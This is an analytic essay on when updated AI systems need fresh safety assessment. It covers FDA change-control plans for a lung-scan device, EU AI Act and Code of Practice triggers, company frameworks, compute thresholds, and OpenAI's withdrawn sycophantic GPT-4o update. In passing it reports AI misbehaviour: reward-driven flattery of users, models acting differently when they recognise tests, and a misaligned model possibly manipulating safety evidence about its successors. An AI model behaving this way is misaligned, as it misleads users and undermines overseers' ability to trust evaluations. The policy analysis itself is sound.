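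Detailed results can help developers tune a device to the test. The Fibresolve paper reports, for example, that both versions detected only 11.8 percent of IPF cases among patients with well-preserved lung function. This figure is useful to doctors, but the developers of a third version could also use it to see where they could gain most on this particular test. The safest remedy is to keep adding new patients to the test, which takes time and money that the plan was partly meant to save.

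### Losses in small groups of patients

An update can do well on average and still harm a subgroup. In the original Fibresolve study, specificity was 82 percent for all scans within the approved slice thickness but only 68 percent for those with the thinnest slices. Among patients without IPF, results were correct for 25 of 37 in the thinnest-slice group and 55 of 60 in the others. If an update corrected all five false positives in the other groups but caused five more in the thinnest-slice group, overall specificity would stay at 82 percent, while specificity for the thinnest slices would fall to 54 percent.

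FDA therefore asks manufacturers to identify high-risk subgroups in advance, evaluate them separately and monitor them after release. This is the right response, but it requires enough patients in each group. The Fibresolve test set has only eight IPF patients with 3-millimetre slices, so one patient changes the group's sensitivity by 12.5 percentage points. No test on eight patients can reliably rule out a 10-point loss. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that the protocol requires a non-inferiority check for subgroups, but they describe their subgroup results as exploratory and suitable only for finding gross inconsistencies.

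A manufacturer could collect data from more patients in the groups that matter most, or leave a group out of the update and keep using the old model for it. Imvaria already keeps the old model for patients without lung function measurements, though it does so because data is missing, not because of poor performance.

### Harms that the tests do not measure

A plan covers only the harms that someone thought to measure. This is less of a problem for Fibresolve than for many AI systems because Fibresolve can give only two answers. But errors that count equally in the statistics can have different consequences. A patient whom the software wrongly flags for IPF may miss treatment that could have cured the disease they actually have. If an update caused the same number of false alarms, but more of them in patients with curable diseases, specificity would stay the same and the harm would increase.

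FDA responds partly by keeping the changes narrow and partly by expecting manufacturers to monitor devices in use. But monitoring can be slow. In the Fibresolve test group, the median time from first assessment to final diagnosis was 213 days, so a hospital might not learn of a new version's mistakes for more than half a year. *AEGIS*, a paper on governing medical AI after release, adds that FDA's adverse event database cannot capture a gradual decline in accuracy, because such a decline is not a reportable event.

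Outsiders also cannot easily tell what monitoring a plan includes. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* examined 34 devices with plans, using data up to April 2026. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or stated how large a decline would trigger retraining. The confidential plans may contain these details.

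Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 percent, had a plan. They considered the low uptake a missed opportunity and could not identify the barriers. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 72 percent of the plans' public descriptions covered the list of modifications, the protocol, the impact assessment and how users would learn of changes. Numbers are rising in radiology, where FDA cleared 22 of the 34 devices with plans in 2025 alone. These counts of plans and disclosures do not show whether updates made under the plans have been safe.

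### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a similar arrangement for high-risk AI systems. These include AI medical devices that need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks whether a device meets the legal requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented during the initial assessment.

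The Act gives less guidance than FDA on what such a plan must contain. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must define the permitted changes. A provider might therefore describe a change as broadly as "retraining on new data", and the exemption would then be safe for patients only if the assessor insisted on specific tests and limits.

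These rules do not yet apply to medical devices. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) explains that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted in July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements to August 2028. The regulation also lets the European Commission limit requirements that duplicate equally protective rules for medical devices, and the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the details. In the meantime, manufacturers can consult MDCG 2025-6, non-binding guidance from 2025 on combining the assessments under the two laws.

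The EU's separate medical device law already applies, and it may treat an update to a model as a significant change that requires a new assessment. According to Freyer and colleagues, the cost often leads manufacturers to sell devices whose models never change. In December 2025, the Commission proposed adding predetermined change control plans to that law, and negotiations were still under way in late 2026. Freyer and colleagues welcome the proposal but note that manufacturers often cannot anticipate how an innovative device will need to change. They add that in the United States, how flexible a plan can be depends on what the regulator will accept.

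## When a changed general-purpose model must be assessed again

The FDA can agree on tests in advance for a device like Fibresolve because it answers one question about one kind of patient. A large language model, however, may write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs, and its developer may retrain it several times a year. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for these general-purpose AI models, and some developers have written their own safety frameworks. Both need to specify which changes call for a new safety assessment and who decides.

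### Changes by the provider and by other companies

The strictest EU duties concern models with systemic risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The AI Act presumes this risk if training the model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the Act. They do not bind companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

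Under the guidelines, anything a provider does to its own model after the first large training run, such as fine-tuning or compressing it, is part of the same model's life. The provider must assess and reduce systemic risk throughout that life, so no particular amount of retraining automatically invalidates the old evidence.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification as an indication of such a change if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute (the total number of operations). For a model trained with 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

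Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training data. Fine-tuning all the weights doesn't change their number, so a company crosses the limit only if it uses more than a third as much data as the original training did. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that means more than 5 trillion.

A company that does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. This is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP for other general-purpose models. The substitute is usually stricter, because most models in each class used more compute than the threshold for that class.

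A company that crosses the limit has to document only its modification and the new data, and the original documentation still covers the rest. But if the original model had systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the company must notify the Commission and assess that risk. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen the effects of such a large modification. This implies that the original assessment should already cover foreseeable smaller ones. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifications above the limit as exceptional.

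### When a safety justification no longer holds

Providers can show that they meet the systemic-risk duties by following the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Before releasing a model, a provider that has signed the Code prepares a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The Ariane inquiry board wanted a similar statement of restrictions for every mission-critical device.

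The provider must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code gives five examples of such grounds, shown here with hypothetical cases.

| Ground for an update | Hypothetical case |
|---|---|
| A listed condition has occurred | The report assumed that customers could not fine-tune the model, and now they can |
| The model's capabilities, tendencies or available tools change materially | The provider trains the model further or lets it run programs |
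| Its use changes materially | Banks start using a writing assistant to approve payments |
| A serious incident or near miss occurs | A similar model from another company helps someone attack a power grid |
| New findings cast doubt on the old evaluations | Researchers find that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test |

In the last three cases, the provider may not have changed the model. Old evidence can stop being valid because the model's surroundings have changed, as happened with the Ariane 4 software reused on Ariane 5.

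An update to the report requires a full assessment of systemic risk, but the provider does not have to duplicate earlier parts "that are still appropriate". The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" broadly, roughly as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so much still depends on the provider's judgement. Literature reviews, incident records and studies of how criminals work remain as valid after retraining as before, because they do not depend on the model's weights. Results from the old model are harder to reuse. After an update to improve programming, for example, a provider could not safely assume that the results on chemical weapons still hold, because narrow fine-tuning has changed models' behaviour on unrelated subjects.

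If a deliberate change to the model requires an update, the provider must finish the assessment before releasing the new version. If an update is required for another reason, the provider has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish the assessment. The provider also runs lighter evaluations at points chosen in advance, such as after a certain time or amount of training, and the results can lead to a full assessment.

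Even if nothing else has triggered an update, the provider must send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. A model is exempt if its capabilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed, or if the provider will release a more capable model within a month.

The provider decides whether any of the grounds exist. The AI Office receives each updated report within five business days of its confirmation, or up to 15 business days later if the provider first sends an interim report and the Office believes the provider is acting in good faith. The Office does not have to agree before the new version goes into use. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Office has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when these are not enough.

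### Similarly safe or safer models

The Code also lets a provider rely on evidence from a different model. The older model, called the safe reference model, must normally have completed a full assessment with an acceptable result. The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the harm could occur.
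- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks of dangerous capability, within a negligible margin of error.
- No known difference between the models could foreseeably increase the risk by a material amount.

The provider then does not need independent external evaluators for that risk. If the new model meets the conditions for every identified risk, the six-month updates are also no longer compulsory. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, Anthropic's large, medium and small models, at the same time. If the company can show that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet similar protections, it can use much of the same evidence for both.

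This is reasonable for a smaller model from the same family, but the second condition is hard to apply. If two equally capable models take ten independent benchmarks, the chance that the new model scores no higher on any of them is 1 in 2<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.1 percent, ignoring ties. Almost every equally capable model therefore needs the margin of error to meet the condition, and the Code does not set the size of that margin. The Code also allows providers to disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.

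Capability benchmarks also miss changes in what a model tends to do. Fine-tuning may make a model more likely to help someone build a weapon, even if it adds nothing to the model's knowledge of weapons. Only the third condition covers such changes, and it concerns differences that the provider knows about or has reason to suspect.

The requirements for the reference model also have a gap. A model released before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference model without a full assessment, as long as the provider knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the assessment it skipped. The newer model can stay in use during that time, even though the evidence for it has lapsed.

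### Triggers in the companies' own frameworks

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic organise theirs around different events.

At OpenAI the main trigger is deployment. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with EU and Californian law, every covered model goes through a set of evaluations before release. OpenAI decides in advance which scores might indicate a higher tier of risk. A high score is not conclusive, so the company also considers other evidence, such as experts' attempts to make the model misbehave. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership.

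OpenAI treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people may later find better ways to use the same model. A finding that a model can plan a cyberattack stays true as long as the weights don't change, but a model that fails the test may pass it a year later with better tools.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 relies on thresholds of capability and use. A model reaches one of them if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Each threshold calls for stronger protections and, in Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, a strong argument that the risk remains low. Anthropic publishes its own reasoning in Risk Reports and aims to have outside experts review them.

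Anthropic notes that a developer might write one analysis for "a broad category of models" instead of a new one for each release. This could save a lot of work, but someone still has to show that each new model belongs to the category. A retrained model might fall outside it even if it has the same size and name as its predecessor.

Another threshold concerns the speed of progress. Anthropic would consider it met if, among other conditions, it observed or expected AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, and AI's contribution to research could plausibly explain much of the increase. In Anthropic's example, normal progress is equivalent to multiplying the resources behind a model by 9 in a year, and double the rate means multiplying them by 81. Over six months, the factor would be 3 at the normal rate and 9 at the doubled rate. At the doubled rate, a fixed interval between reports,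 like the one in the Code, would allow much more change to build up.

Companies increasingly use AI models in their own research, and Anthropic also warns in the policy that a misaligned model could manipulate the evidence about its successors' safety. Conventional recertification rarely has to consider this problem. If a company found that a model had done this, it would have to re-examine every result the model had helped to produce, including results about unchanged models.

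### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI explained the failure in a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, and then in a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

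For the update, OpenAI trained an existing model further, scoring its answers with several reward signals and adjusting the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update combined several changes, intended among other things to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

OpenAI first blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. In its second, more informative account, it said each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but it believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For the same reason, the FAA generally did not accept separate tests of trims in aircraft software. OpenAI did evaluate the combined model before release, which leaves open why those checks failed.

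Standard evaluations of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. None of the release checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the good evaluation and trial results, and later called this the wrong decision.

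The user trial was a particularly weak check on this update because it measured users' approval, which OpenAI had trained the model partly to win. Flattery could therefore raise the model's scores in both training and the trial.

The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it started returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. As with the A320, the company could act before it fully understood the cause because it had kept an earlier version that it considered acceptable. It was also much faster than the airlines because it controlled the computers that ran the model.

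OpenAI then changed its release process. It undertook to:

- add tests for sycophancy;
- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as reasons to block a release;
- give more weight to the opinions of expert testers, even when the numbers look good;
- try some updates first with users who volunteer;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

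The company had expected the update to be fairly subtle and had not announced it in advance. It concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

The current EU rules might not have prevented this. Under the Code, further training is a ground for a new assessment if it materially changes a model's tendencies, but before the release OpenAI had little evidence of such a change beyond the testers' unease. Sycophancy is also not one of the four risks every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A provider could identify it as an additional systemic risk or as a form of manipulation, but only if someone had already recognised the danger.

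A trigger based on a change's effects therefore works only if the provider can detect those effects. OpenAI evaluated every update, so it did not have to predict the effects, but it could still miss any it had no test for.

### Compute as a measure of change

The FAA told aircraft developers not to classify a change by counting lines of code, because a small edit can have a large effect. The same objection applies to the one-third test, as four changes to the model from the earlier example illustrate. That model took 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and 15 trillion tokens to train. The first two changes use 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, as many examples as Betley and colleagues used to make GPT-4o broadly misaligned.

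| Change | Made by | Compute | Consequence under the EU rules for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples | Another company | About 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP | Normally none for that company |
| Fine-tuning on the same examples | The provider | About 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP | New assessment if the model's tendencies change materially |
| Permission to run programs, with the same weights | The provider | None | New assessment if this materially changes what the model can do |
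| Training on another 7 trillion tokens | Another company | 2.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | The company becomes a provider and must assess systemic risk |

The first two changes produce the same model, and the fine-tuning uses less than a millionth of the compute limit. Yet only the provider would have to consider a new assessment. The third change requires no training but could be the most dangerous.

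The Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but uses it for practical reasons. Compute is a single number that companies can estimate fairly easily. They know it before a large training run because they have to reserve the computers, whereas they can measure a model's capabilities only after at least part of the training. A test based on capabilities would also require every company that fine-tunes a model to evaluate it just to find out whether the rules required an evaluation. Thousands of small companies adapt models for purposes such as answering customers' questions, and most of these changes are probably harmless.

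The one-third test also has a narrower purpose than an impact analysis. It determines who is responsible for a modified model, much as NASA's percentages of edited code classify reused software without determining which tests to repeat. When a provider changes its own model, reassessment under the Code depends on the effects of the change, and compute is only one possible trigger for lighter evaluations.

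This makes compute a reasonable basis for requiring an additional assessment. A company that has used a third of the original compute has very probably changed the model enough to justify one. A company that fine-tunes a model with little compute should not take that as evidence that the old assessment still holds. It could at least rerun the original provider's automated safety tests where these are public, which would cost little compared with building a product. The Commission says it will keep looking for other criteria that smaller companies can apply easily, and that its approach may change as the technology does.
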